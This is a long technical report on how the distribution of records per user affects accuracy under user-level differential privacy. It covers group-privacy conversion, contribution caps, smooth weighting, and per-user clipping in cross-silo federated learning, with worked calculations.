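# How the distribution of records per user affects the privacy-utility trade-off under user-level differential privacy

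## What is being varied, and what does the privacy guarantee hold fixed?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics, or a trained machine-learning model, computed from people's data. A procedure meets the standard if its output would have been almost equally likely with any one person's data left out. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) traces the definition to work published in 2006 by Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith. Procedures usually meet the standard by adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. Researchers call this the privacy-utility trade-off, where utility means how well the model does its job, for instance how many unseen examples it classifies correctly.

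People rarely contribute just one record each. One cardholder may buy something twice a month and another twice a day, and either may hold cards from several companies. User-level differential privacy covers everything a person contributed, whether that is one record or a thousand. The number of records per person, and how they are split among data holders, can vary widely between datasets. The guarantee must hold for every user in all of these cases, so the differences change the accuracy of the results.

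### Neighbouring datasets and the unit of privacy

The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one unit of data. Such a pair are neighbours. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set Z of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ Z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ Z] + δ.

The privacy budget consists of ε and δ, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Ignoring δ, the presence of one unit can make an outcome at most about 11 percent likelier at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 times likelier at ε = 1, and about 22,000 times likelier at ε = 10. The δ term allows for rare failures and must stay well below 1/n, where n is the number of people, because publishing the full data of one person chosen at random satisfies the definition once δ exceeds 1/n. Near and Darais (2023) give this warning in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy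 Guarantees*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replaced with a final version in March 2025.

The same inequality limits how well an attacker can tell from the output whether someone's data was included. In the version Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give, when ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1 percent of the absent people can correctly flag at most about 2.7 percent of those present.

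The formula does not specify what one unit is. Under record-level differential privacy, which NIST calls *event-level privacy*, D and D′ differ in a single record, such as one purchase. Under user-level differential privacy, they differ in all the records of one user. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) adopted the user-level version for phone keyboards because one person can supply thousands of typed words and may type the same sensitive phrase many times.

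Near and Darais illustrate the difference between record-level and user-level privacy with a shop that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. Record-level privacy hides any single sale, but not whether that customer bought fewer than 30 lattes or more than 200, because the datasets for those two cases differ by many records. Under user-level privacy, any two purchase histories for the customer produce neighbouring datasets, so the guarantee hides that difference too.

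Definitions of neighbouring datasets vary, which usually changes the guarantee by a constant factor. Some form D′ by adding or removing one user, while others replace one user's data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, describes the replacement guarantee as about twice as strong, because a replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition. *Hybrid-PDP* (2026) also counts two datasets as neighbours when they differ in only some of one user's records. Its definitions assume that each record has exactly one owner, which excludes cases like a photograph of two people.

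### Noise, sensitivity and the cost of many rounds

Sensitivity is the most that one unit can change the quantity to which the procedure adds noise. For the latte count, record-level sensitivity is 1, because adding or removing one sale changes the total by one. User-level sensitivity is the largest number of lattes that any customer could buy, which has no limit unless the analyst sets one. Near and Darais describe the simplest limit, a contribution cap, which keeps at most k records from each user and discards the rest. The analyst must then either accept k times the record-level sensitivity or use a conversion known as group privacy, which gives a weaker guarantee.

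The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise in proportion to the sensitivity Δ. If f(D) is the true answer, the mechanism releases

f(D) + N(0, σ²Δ²I),

where σ is the noise multiplier, the standard deviation of the noise divided by the sensitivity. With σ = 5 and Δ = 2, every coordinate of the answer receives noise with a standard deviation of 10. The privacy of one release depends on σ and not on Δ. Halving the sensitivity therefore halves the noise and leaves the guarantee where it was, which is why so much of the work on uneven data goes into keeping the sensitivity down.

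In model training, the released quantity is an update, a vector of changes to the model's parameters, which has no natural maximum length. Training procedures therefore clip updates, scaling any that are longer than a clipping bound C down to length C. They can clip the update from a single record, a whole institution or one user. Per-user clipping gives a user-level sensitivity that does not depend on how many records the user has.

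Training also takes many rounds, and each round leaks a little more about the same people. The crude way to keep count is to add up the ε values, so that ten analyses at ε = 0.1 cost at most 1 in total. Rényi accounting does much better for Gaussian noise. It measures the loss of one round at a whole range of orders α > 1, where the loss is α/(2σ²); over T rounds the losses add to Tα/(2σ²), and one conversion at the end gives

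ε = Tα/(2σ²) + ln((α−1)/α) − (ln δ + ln α)/(α−1),

with α chosen to make ε as small as possible. At σ = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this comes to about 0.79 for one round, 2.8 for ten and 10.7 for a hundred. Adding up a hundred single-round values would have given 79, with a δ a hundred times larger as well.

### Federated averaging, devices and silos

Much of the research on user-level privacy uses federated learning, in which data owners train a model together without handing over their data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a random fraction of the participants, or clients. Each client runs several passes of ordinary training on its own records and returns the result, and the server replaces its model with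 a weighted average of these results.

The weight of client k in that average is n_k/n, its share of all the records. Without privacy, this weighting is a natural choice because it makes the average follow the error over all the data. User-level differential privacy conflicts with it because the guarantee requires a limit on how far any one person can move the model, however much data that person has.

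In the original setting, each client was a phone, and each phone stood for one user. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls this the cross-device setting. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. Cross-device systems may have up to 10¹⁰ clients, only a fraction of which are available at any moment. Cross-silo systems typically have between 2 and 100, and nearly all of them are always available.

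It matters more for privacy that a person can appear in several silos, for example by attending several hospitals. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, define neighbours by letting one person's records change in every silo at once. If each of k silos separately protects the person with a budget of (ε, δ), the standard bound for all their outputs together is only (kε, kδ). Under this bound, five hospitals that each guarantee ε = 1 together guarantee only ε = 5 for a patient with records at all of them.

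*ULDP-FL* (Kato, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) introduces a training method for this situation and reports the main controlled experiment on how the arrangement of records affects it. The paper defines user-level privacy over the combined data of all silos. This assumes that the silos have already matched their records to shared user identifiers, because otherwise nobody could tell which records belong to the same person.

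### Counts, places and distributions

Papers in this literature tend to conflate three kinds of unevenness. The first is inequality in the number of records per user, which is what skew means here. The second is how a single user's records are divided among silos. For example, a patient with 300 test results may have all of them at one hospital or 60 at each of five. The third is variation in what the records look like, as when a cancer centre and a maternity ward see different patients, or one person's handwriting differs from another's. Statisticians call such data non-iid (not independent and identically distributed) because the records don't all come from the same distribution.

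Any of these can occur without the others. A thousand users can hold 25 records each while every user has examples of only two digits, and when the number of records per user is very skewed, all the records can still come from the same distribution.

Papers classify unequal record counts differently. McMahan and Moore's team listed "non-IID" and "unbalanced" as two separate properties of phone data. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) treats unequal quantity as one type of non-IID data, alongside differences in labels and in input features. In the literature that *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) surveys, label differences are the most studied type, followed by quantity differences. These classifications describe clients, and a client may not be a single user. When the client is a phone, its record count is its user's record count. For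 a hospital, "quantity skew" refers to the size of the hospital's dataset, and a large hospital may have many patients with one record each. A cross-silo study of quantity skew may therefore be unrelated to records per person.

The usual model for unequal record counts is Zipf's law. Rank the users from most records to fewest. The user of rank r then holds a share of the total proportional to r^(−a), so that among U users and N records

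n_r = N · r^(−a) / (1^(−a) + 2^(−a) + … + U^(−a)).

The exponent a sets how concentrated the records are among users. Kato and colleagues call it α, but this report uses α for the Rényi order. At a = 0, every user holds the same number of records. With 25,000 records, 100 users and a = 0.5, which is close to one of the settings in Kato and colleagues' experiment on credit-card data, the sum in the denominator is about 18.59 and the counts are as follows.

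| User's rank | Records under Zipf's law, a = 0.5 | Records under an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,345 | 250 |
| 2 | 951 | 250 |
| 10 | 425 | 250 |
| 25 | 269 | 250 |
| 50 | 190 | 250 |
| 100 | 134 | 250 |

The top user has about five times as many records as the average user and ten times as many as the user with the fewest. The ten heaviest users hold 27 percent of the records, compared with 10 percent under an even split, and 72 of the 100 users have fewer than the average. In federated averaging with each user as a client, the top user's weight would rise from 1 percent to 5.4 percent.

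This skew is mild. With a = 1, the top user would hold about 4,820 records and the last user 48. How unevenly records are spread also depends on the number of users. If 1,000 users share the same 25,000 records at a = 0.5, the average falls to 25 and the top user has about 405, 16 times the average.

The experiment's "uniform" setting assigns each record to a random user, with every user equally likely. In the 100-user case, the number of records per user therefore averages 250 with a standard deviation of about 16, which is small enough to ignore compared with the spread in the Zipf case.

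The "zipf" setting changes two things at once. Kato and colleagues drew the number of records per user from a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 0.5, then divided each user's records among the silos by a second Zipf distribution with an exponent of 2.0. With five silos, that puts about 68 percent of a user's records in one silo and under 3 percent in the smallest, or roughly 919, 230, 102, 57 and 37 records for the top user in the table. The uniform setting spreads each user's records about evenly over the silos. The comparison alone therefore doesn't show whether a difference in accuracy comes from skew between users, from the concentration of each user's records in one silo, or from both.

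### The same σ or the same ε

A fair test of how the distribution of records per user affects accuracy has to keep the privacy guarantee fixed, which can be done in two ways.

Utility at a fixed noise multiplier is the accuracy a model reaches when every run uses the same σ. Kato and colleagues used σ = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ in all their privacy comparisons, and they plotted accuracy and accumulated ε by round in separate panels. The amount of noise still differed across methods, because noise is σ times the sensitivity and they set the clipping bound C separately for each method.

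To measure utility at a fixed ε, the experimenter first picks a target such as ε = 2.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, then calculates the σ that reaches it for the planned number of rounds T and trains with that σ. The accounting formula above depends on σ and T only through T/σ². Ten rounds at σ = 5 give ε of about 2.8, so a hundred rounds at the same ε need σ of about 15.8, which is about three times the noise in every round.

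The same noise multiplier σ can correspond to very different privacy budgets ε. A 2017 paper by McMahan, Ramage and colleagues tabulates ε for a million users and a σ of 1.0. After a million rounds, ε is 0.73 if each round draws about 10 users and 187 if each draws about 10,000. The noise also does less harm in the larger rounds. Its size relative to one user's contribution is the same, but averaging over 10,000 users shrinks it a thousand times more than averaging over 10.

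Suppose that skewed records slow learning, so that a model needs 200 rounds instead of 100 to reach some accuracy. At σ = 5, the final accuracy may look the same, but ε has risen from 10.7 to 16.5. A comparison at fixed σ is therefore reliable only between points at the same round, or when the ε curve is shown alongside.

A fixed ε is closer to what a person in the data would want to know, but only if the rest of the guarantee matches. Near and Darais warn that two ε values are not directly comparable when they come with different δ or different units of privacy, so ε = 2.5 per user and ε = 2.5 per record are different guarantees. Even when these match, ε is a coarse summary. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a single (ε, δ) pair gives pessimistic estimates of the risk from attacks. For the hundred rounds at σ = 5, ε = 10.7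 alone puts almost no limit on an attacker, but the exact calculation for Gaussian noise shows that an attacker who wrongly flags 1 percent of absent users can correctly flag at most about 37 percent of those present. σ and the number of rounds therefore give more information about attack risk than the ε computed from them.

The training method determines whether it matters if a comparison fixes σ or ε. In per-user clipping without sampling, for example, ε depends only on σ, δ and the number of rounds. Moving records from one user to another therefore leaves ε unchanged, and comparing uniform with Zipf-shaped data at fixed σ also compares them at fixed ε. In other methods, ε also depends on the contribution cap or on the size of each silo's dataset. Runs with the same σ can then have very different privacy guarantees, so an accuracy curve is hard to interpret without its ε.

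## Why does skew cost so much when noise follows the heaviest user?

Most established software for private training protects single records, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data*. Capping the number of records per user and then applying the group-privacy conversion gives a user-level guarantee. Kato and colleagues built one of their baselines, ULDP-GROUP-k, this way.

### From one record to k records

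Take a procedure M that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for single records, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in k records. One can get from D to D′ by changing one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε and adds at most δ, and every later change also multiplies the δ terms that have already piled up. After k changes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ Z] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ Z] + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ.

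So ε grows in proportion to k, while δ grows exponentially. At a record-level ε of 1 and k = 32, the sum in brackets is about 4.6 × 10¹³, so a user-level δ of 10⁻⁵ requires a record-level δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends record-level training at ε/b and δ/b for a cap of b records, but this δ is too large. For a user-level ε of 8 and a cap of 32, δ should be divided by about 10,500 rather than 32.

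*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) gives a rule for groups under Rényi accounting. If the loss for one record is at most ρ at order α, then the loss for a group of 2^c records is at most 3^c · ρ at order α/2^c, provided that α is at least 2^(c+1). The factor is 243 for 32 records (c = 5) and 729 for 64. Kato and colleagues print this lemma with k in place of c, for groups of k records. As printed, their version would multiply the loss for 32 records by 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. The ε values they report are only in the thousands, so the error seems confined to the printed lemma.

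Those values come from a calculation that models an ordinary run of DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for record-level private training. At each step, DP-SGD samples each record with a small probability, clips the gradient of each sampled record and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Kato and colleagues used σ = 5, a sampling rate of 0.01, 100,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. For one record, ε is 2.85, which many practitioners would accept, but it rises to about 2,100 for 32 records and 11,400 for 64. The (ε, δ) formula and the Rényi rule gave results within a factor of about three of each other, so under either one a user with 32 records has no meaningful guarantee.

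ULDP-GROUP-k puts the same conversion inside federated training:

1. The silos keep at most k records of each user, counted over all silos together, and ignore the rest.
2. In each round, every silo starts from the current global model and trains on its kept records with DP-SGD. The server averages the results.
3. At the end, the accountant computes the Rényi loss for a single record. Each record lies in only one silo, so the silo with the largest loss determines it.
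4. The group rule converts that loss into a guarantee for any k records. Because no user has more than k, this is also a user-level guarantee.

The noise in step 2 doesn't depend on the cap k. Raising k therefore gives the model more data at the same σ, and the loss of privacy shows up only as a larger ε. The method can look accurate in training even when ε is too large to protect anyone.

### How much of this is bad accounting?

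Some of the damage comes from converting record-level privacy to user-level privacy, not from the heavy user. Under the Gaussian mechanism without sampling, a group of k records can move the answer k times as far as one record, so the Rényi loss grows by a factor of k², or 1,024 for 32 records. *PHSafe* (2025), which describes the privacy method for a file of the 2020 US census, uses this quadratic rule, based on the group bounds in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016). Mironov's rule works for any mechanism but is looser. For 32 records, it multiplies the loss by 3⁵ and starts from an order 32 times higher, where the Gaussian loss is also 32 times as large, for a total factor of 7,776.

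Sampling widens the gap further in principle, because a user's records rarely appear in the same batch. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* that when two datasets differ in m records, their batches differ in only qm records on average, where q is the sampling rate. That is 0.32 records per step in the example above. A conversion that treats the algorithm as a black box cannot use this fact. Their direct analysis needs less noise by a factor of roughly m^0.58, or about 7.5 for 32 records. In several practical settings, it cuts the noise by more than a factor of ten.

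*Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) handles the same problem by treating each step as a Gaussian mechanism with random sensitivity, equal to the number of the group's k records that land in the batch. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (2024) uses this approach to derive tight guarantees, and an open-source accounting library now supports it. In the σ = 5 example, a rough calculation using this approach gives an ε of about 300 for 32 records and a little over 1,000 for 64. These values are much lower than 2,100 and 11,400, but they are still too high to be useful as guarantees.

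Under the plain Gaussian mechanism, a user with K records needs K times the noise to get the same protection as a user with one record (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026, *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*). The DP-SGD run above would need σ of about 160 to bring ε back to 2.85 for a user with 32 records.

Even so, *How to DP-fy Your Data* reports that under the tighter accounting, with the batch size and number of steps fixed, a higher cap barely changes ε. This is because a higher cap keeps more records in the dataset, so each record is less likely to enter a batch. If n_k records remain after capping each user at k, a batch of B records contains on average B · k/n_k records from a user at the cap. If 100 users hold 250 records each and B is 100, this average is 1 for every cap up to 250.

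When records are spread unevenly across users, the cap changes the heaviest user's share of the remaining data, k/n_k, which determines how much noise everyone needs. In the Zipf allocation from the previous section, where 100 users share 25,000 records with a = 0.5, that share is about 1% at a cap of 134, 1.3% at a cap of 250 and 5.4% with no cap.

### Where to put the cap

Kato and colleagues describe how setting the cap k as high as the heaviest user's record count leads to excessive noise, while a lower cap discards data and may bias the model. Amin, Kulesza and colleagues had analysed this choice in detail in *Bounding User Contributions* (2019), starting with the simplest case, a private sum.

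Suppose user i contributes a non-negative number x_i, such as a count of records, and an analyst wants the total. The analyst replaces every x_i above k by k, which makes the user-level sensitivity k, and adds noise from the Laplace distribution, whose average size is k/ε. The expected error is then at most

k/ε + Σ_i max(0, x_i − k).

The first part of the error bound is noise, and the second is the records the cap removes. Raising the cap by one record adds 1/ε to the noise and recovers one record from each user above the cap. This lowers the bound as long as more than 1/ε users are above the cap. The best cap is therefore the ⌈1/ε⌉-th largest contribution, with 1/ε rounded up. How far users exceed the cap doesn't affect this choice. Amin and colleagues also show that the true expected error is at least half the bound, so the rule is close to the best possible for this kind of mechanism.

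At ε = 0.1 the rule picks the tenth-largest contribution. Applied to the 25,000 records, it gives these bounds:

| Allocation and cap | Noise | Records cut off | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, cap 250 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Zipf, cap 1,345 (nobody capped) | 13,450 | 0 | 13,450 |
| Zipf, cap 425 (tenth largest) | 4,250 | 2,500 | 6,750 |
| Zipf, cap 190 (median) | 1,900 | 7,650 | 9,550 |

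At ε = 0.1 with the best cap, skew makes the error 2.7 times as large. When 1/ε is a whole number, the bound at the best cap equals the number of records that the 1/ε heaviest users hold together. The relative errors are therefore the shares of the ten heaviest users, 27 percent in the Zipf case and 10 percent in the even case. At ε = 1 only the heaviest user counts, and the bounds are 1,345 and 250. At ε = 0.01 all hundred users count, so both bounds equal the total of 25,000 records and neither answer is worth publishing.

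Amin and colleagues tested the ⌈1/ε⌉ rule by releasing the total number of ratings in MovieLens, a public dataset of 20 million film ratings by 138,000 people. They compared it with capping at the median, then a common rule of thumb, and at the 95th percentile, averaging over 1,000 runs. Each fixed percentile worked well at one value of ε. At a larger ε the cap discarded too many ratings, and at a smaller ε noise caused most of the error. The ⌈1/ε⌉ rule did at least as well nearly everywhere. At ε = 0.01 it trims 100 of the 138,000 users, whereas the median trims half. *How to DP-fy Your Data* still suggests the median as a starting cap for DP-SGD, but adds that the cap can be tuned.

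Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the tenth-largest contribution is private, so the analyst must estimate it privately or rely on outside knowledge to apply the rule. Liu, Suresh and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for counts over d categories in *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy*. With Laplace noise, a cap at the ⌈d/ε⌉-th largest user total gives at most twice the error of the best cap on any dataset. They also give ways to choose a cap privately for Gaussian noise, and found that a small extra privacy budget was enough.

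### What the cap does to a trained model

In a sum, the cap only makes the answer too small. In learning, it also reduces heavy users' influence on the model, and these users may behave differently from occasional ones.

Amin and colleagues assume that each record arises in two stages. Chance first picks a user, with user j having probability p_j, and then picks a record from that user's own distribution. The algorithm keeps the first k records of each user and trains a private model on what remains. Let n_j be the number of records of user j, n the total, and L_j(h) the expected error of a model h on user j's data. With probability at least 1 − β, the private model is worse than the best available model by at most

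2 · max_h | Σ_j (min(n_j, k)/n_k − n_j/n) · L_j(h) | + O(√(d · log(n/β)/n_k)) + F(k/n_k, 1/ε, 3/β).

The first term is the bias, which compares each user's share of the capped data with their share of the original data. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which grows when the cap discards records. In this term, d measures the complexity of the model class. F is the error from the privacy noise. It depends on the training method, and for one standard method it grows as the square of k/(n_k ε). The ratio k/n_k also governed the batches in DP-SGD.

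On the Zipf allocation, the cap changes these quantities as follows.

| Cap | Records kept | Share of a user at the cap, k/n_k | Share of the ten heaviest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 5.4% | 27% |
| 250 | 19,600 | 1.3% | 13% |
| 134 | 13,400 | 1.0% | 10% |

The noise term grows as the square of k/n_k, so without a cap it is 29 times as large as under an even split. A cap of 250 records per user reduces this to 1.6 times but discards a fifth of the records. It also halves the weight of the ten heaviest users, and whether this matters depends on how much they differ from the others.

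If every user's records come from the same distribution, L_j(h) is the same for all j. Both sets of shares add up to one, so the differences between them cancel and the bias is zero at any cap. Amin and colleagues bound the sum inside the bias term in two ways. One bound is √(2V · n/n_k), where V is the variance of L_j(h) between users, so it is zero when users are alike. The other, √(½ · ln(n/n_k)), holds however different the users are and depends only on the fraction of records that survive the cap. Skewed counts therefore add noise and reduce the sample size when users are alike, but cause no bias. When users also differ, as practitioners would normally expect, all three terms matter.

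### A cost that more data does not remove

Amin and colleagues argue that, unlike most statistical error, part of the error here does not shrink as data accumulate. In their model, user j supplies a fixed fraction p_j of the records, however many there are. If the cap grows in step with the dataset, k/n_k stays constant and so does the noise term. If the cap grows more slowly, the noise term vanishes, but more and more users reach the cap, so the capped data approach a population in which every user counts equally. A model that suits that population will suit the original one only by luck.

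Amin and colleagues simulated users with p_j proportional to 1/j^a for a = 1.02, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, set ε = 1, and added the bias and noise bounds for a range of caps. For every a, the smallest combined bound was well above zero. At the best cap only two to eight users lost records, much as in the private sum, where about 1/ε users do. These are bounds, not measured errors of trained models, and the bias bound assumes that users may differ as much as possible. Amin and colleagues leave open whether a better mechanism could eliminate this error, but they suspect that none can, because a few individuals supply a fixed fraction of the data and a private method must either hide them with noise or suppress them.

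That argument depends on the heaviest users keeping their share as the dataset grows, which they do only under some kinds of skew. Under Zipf's law with a above 1, the top user's share levels off as users are added, at about 38 percent for a = 1.5 and 2 percent for a = 1.02. With a = 0.5, the value in Kato and colleagues' experiments, it keeps falling, from 5.4 percent with 100 users to 1.6 percent with 1,000 and 0.05 percent with a million. In that case, recruiting more users eventually makes the noise negligible relative to the total, but collecting more records from the same users does not.

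### Using the records that a cap throws away

A cap limits a user's influence by deleting records, which is wasteful, because the guarantee only requires a limit on the influence. Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy*, keep every record and reduce its weight instead. To estimate an average, they give each record of a user with n_q records the weight

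min(k, n_q) / (n_q · n_k).

The user's total weight is then the same as under a cap of k, so the privacy noise is the same, but the estimate averages over all of the user's records. In the Zipf example with k = 250, plain capping leaves 19,600 records, while the weighted average is as precise as an unweighted average of about 22,200 records. The gain is modest, as their theory predicts. For averages, the best cap can have 1.5 times the variance of the best weights, and never more than 4 times.

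The gap can be much larger in linear regression when the features are public and only the labels are private. An algorithm can then see which records are informative about which coefficient and weight them accordingly, whereas a cap treats all of a user's records alike. Epasto and colleagues construct a case in which the cap's disadvantage grows without limit. They also ran both methods on two real datasets: drug reviews (3,107 records from 502 users, at most 63 each) and news items (3,452 records from 297 users, one of whom holds 878). The average squared errors were these:

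| Dataset | ε | Smooth weights | Best cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1 | 3.1 | 24.8 | 95.4 |
| Drugs | 3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| News | 1 | 1,696 | 96,344 | 4,862,671 |
| News | 3 | 166 | 10,648 | 550,989 |

Some of the errors are very large in absolute terms, even though the ratios are impressive. Drug ratings run from 1 to 10, so always guessing 5.5 would give a squared error of at most about 20, and the best cap at ε = 1 has a larger error. News labels run from 0 to 71, so always guessing the midpoint would give at most about 1,260, which is lower than the error of even the smooth weights at ε = 1. With one user holding a quarter of the records, neither method produced a usable model at ε = 1.

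On synthetic data with Zipf-shaped counts, the advantage of the weights also grew as the counts became more unequal. The exponent in those tests describes how quickly large counts become rare, so lower values mean more skew, the opposite of a. Throughout, Epasto and colleagues assume that all users' records come from one distribution and that the number of records per user is public. Their method therefore addresses the wasted data but not the bias from under-representing heavy users.

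In *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, Rameshwar and Tandon (2025) drop the assumption about distributions and look for the method with the smallest error on the worst possible dataset. They consider averages of values between 0 and U, and allow any combination of dropping records and clipping values. The best strategy keeps all the records and narrows the range of values for heavy users. A user with m records can contribute at most U·m to the sum. Let t be the ⌈2/ε⌉-th largest of these maximums across users. Users whose maximum is at most t keep their values unchanged. For other users, the method clips each value to an interval of width t/m centred on U/2, so that changing all m values moves the sum by at most t.

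With U = 1 and ε = 0.1 in the Zipf example, t is about 301, and the heaviest user's values must lie between 0.39 and 0.61. The worst-case error of the average is about 0.20, compared with 0.54 without clipping and 0.10 under an even split. Even the best strategy in this class therefore has about twice the error on the skewed data as on the even data.

Rameshwar and Tandon also dispute that Amin and colleagues' rule is optimal, because the analysis behind it ignores the error from estimating the threshold privately. In simulations with U = 65, they compared their own strategy with a version of Amin and colleagues' method adapted to averages and with plain Laplace noise, which involves no capping. One set-up had 127 users with between 1 and 64 records each. The other had 101 users, one with ten records and the rest with one each. Over 10,000 runs per setting, their strategy had by far the smallest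 error. The older method did slightly worse than plain Laplace noise, partly because it uses half its privacy budget to find the threshold.

The objection is fair, but the comparison favoured the newer method. That method treats the record counts as public, so it uses no privacy budget to choose its threshold. Both test distributions were also symmetric around U/2, where the method centres its clipping intervals, so clipping errors tended to cancel.

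Group privacy with a cap of k gives every record the strict protection that a user with k records needs, which is wasteful for a user with only one. *User-Level Differential Privacy in Medical Machine Learning* (Kaiser, Eigenmann et al., 2025) instead divides each patient's privacy budget by their number of records, so a patient's only X-ray gets the whole budget, while each X-ray of a patient with 50 gets a fiftieth. It enforces this by either sampling records less often from patients who have many or clipping those patients' gradients more tightly.

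The tests of both versions used CheXpert, which has 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with between 1 and 92 images each. The task was to recognise five conditions, such as an enlarged heart, at a user-level ε of 8 and δ of 10⁻⁵. Each test trained an 18-layer image network for 10,000 steps, with caps from 1 to 64 images per patient, and the results are averages of five runs. Under ordinary group privacy, accuracy fell as the cap rose, because the extra images didn't make up for the smaller budget per image. With individual budgets, accuracy hardly changed with the cap, and the two versions performed about equally well. Both came close to a model trained with record-level privacy at ε = 8, although that model gives a patient with 92 images a nominal ε of 736.

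CheXpert is a mild test in one respect, since the average patient has only 3.4 images. Kaiser and colleagues still advise capping records per user where some users hold ten times as many as others, because dividing a budget among very many records leaves little for each. They treat the number of images per patient as public, though in medicine that number can reveal something about a person's health. They abandoned a version that kept the counts private because it had to drop patients from training once their budgets were used up, and networks tend to forget data that disappear partway through.

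## How does clipping each user's update take the record count out of the noise?

Contribution caps and group privacy both derive a limit on one person's influence from a limit on one record's, so more records per user mean more noise or a larger ε. McMahan and colleagues, working on phone keyboards, limited each person's influence directly. Their algorithm, DP-FedAvg, clips the whole update that one user's data produces and adds noise to the sum of the clipped updates. *DP-LAC* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, still calls DP-FedAvg the de facto algorithm for private federated learning.

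DP-FedAvg assumes that one device holds all of a user's data. Kato and colleagues adapted it in two ways to silos such as hospitals, where one patient may have records at several. ULDP-NAIVE clips the update of a whole silo, while ULDP-AVG clips a separate update for each user in each silo. The noise doesn't depend on the record count in either method, but ULDP-NAIVE needs far more noise.

### Clipping a whole silo

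With S silos, one round of ULDP-NAIVE runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current model x to every silo.
2. Each silo trains x on all its records for Q local epochs. Its update is the trained model minus x.
3. The silo scales the update down to length C if it is longer.
4. The silo adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²C²S to every coordinate.
5. The server averages the S noisy updates, multiplies the average by a global learning rate η_g and adds the result to x.

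(The published pseudocode reverses the subtraction in step 2, which would push the model the wrong way.)

Kato and colleagues note that one person may have records in every silo. Each silo's clipped update has length at most C, so the person contributes at most C in each of the S silos, and the sum has sensitivity S·C. The variances of the silos' noise add up to σ²C²S², so the total noise has a standard deviation of σ·S·C, which is σ times the sensitivity.

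This argument misses a factor of two. When a person is removed, a silo still trains on everyone else's records and sends a different update. Both updates have length at most C, but they can point in opposite directions, so they can be 2C apart. *DataGuard* (2026), a paper on private training in specialised chips, gives the sensitivity of this kind of clipping as 2C. For S silos, the safe bound on sensitivity is therefore 2·S·C, and a nominal σ of 5 gives only the protection of σ = 2.5. After 100 rounds at δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 26, not the 10.7 given by the published formula. ULDP-NAIVE is the baseline, so the correction strengthens the case for the alternative.

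ULDP-NAIVE already takes the record count out of the noise, because it clips each silo's update to the same maximum length C whether a person has one record there or a thousand. But the limit on one person's influence is also the limit on everyone's combined influence. The average update is at most C long, while at σ = 5 the noise on each coordinate of that average has a standard deviation of 5C. Adding silos doesn't reduce this noise, because the sensitivity of the summed updates grows in proportion to the number of silos.

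### Clipping each user in each silo

ULDP-AVG splits the training inside each silo by user. Every user u has a weight w_{s,u} in every silo s, and each user's weights add up to one across the silos. In the simplest version every weight is 1/S, though other ways of dividing a user's influence can work better. One round runs as follows:

1. The server sends x to every silo.
2. For each user, the silo makes a fresh copy of x and trains it for Q epochs on that user's records in that silo alone.
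3. The silo subtracts x to get the user's update Δ_{s,u}, scales it down to length C if it is longer, and multiplies it by w_{s,u}.
4. The silo sums these vectors over its users and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²C²/S.
5. The server adds up the silos' totals, divides by U·S, where U is the number of users, multiplies by η_g and adds the result to x.

Suppose a user has records in two silos, each with weight ½, and the updates there have lengths 3C and 0.4C. Clipping shortens the first update to C and leaves the second unchanged. Weighting then reduces their lengths to 0.5C and 0.2C, so together they move the sum by at most 0.7C.

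The general proof compares the sum with and without one user v. Every other user's update depends only on that user's own records and on x, so those updates are the same in both cases and cancel. What remains is the contribution of v, whose length is

‖Σ_s w_{s,v} · clip(Δ_{s,v})‖ ≤ Σ_s w_{s,v} · C = C.

The inequality holds because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, and the last step holds because the weights sum to one. The sensitivity is therefore C, however many records v has and wherever they are. The factor of two from ULDP-NAIVE doesn't arise, because removing a user here deletes a vector without changing the others. The factor would apply if neighbouring datasets differed by replacing one user's data with another's.

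The proof also requires the server to divide by a fixed number. McMahan and colleagues showed that their sensitivity bound gains a factor of two when the divisor depends on which users took part in the round. Kato and colleagues avoid this by treating U as known to the server and the silos.

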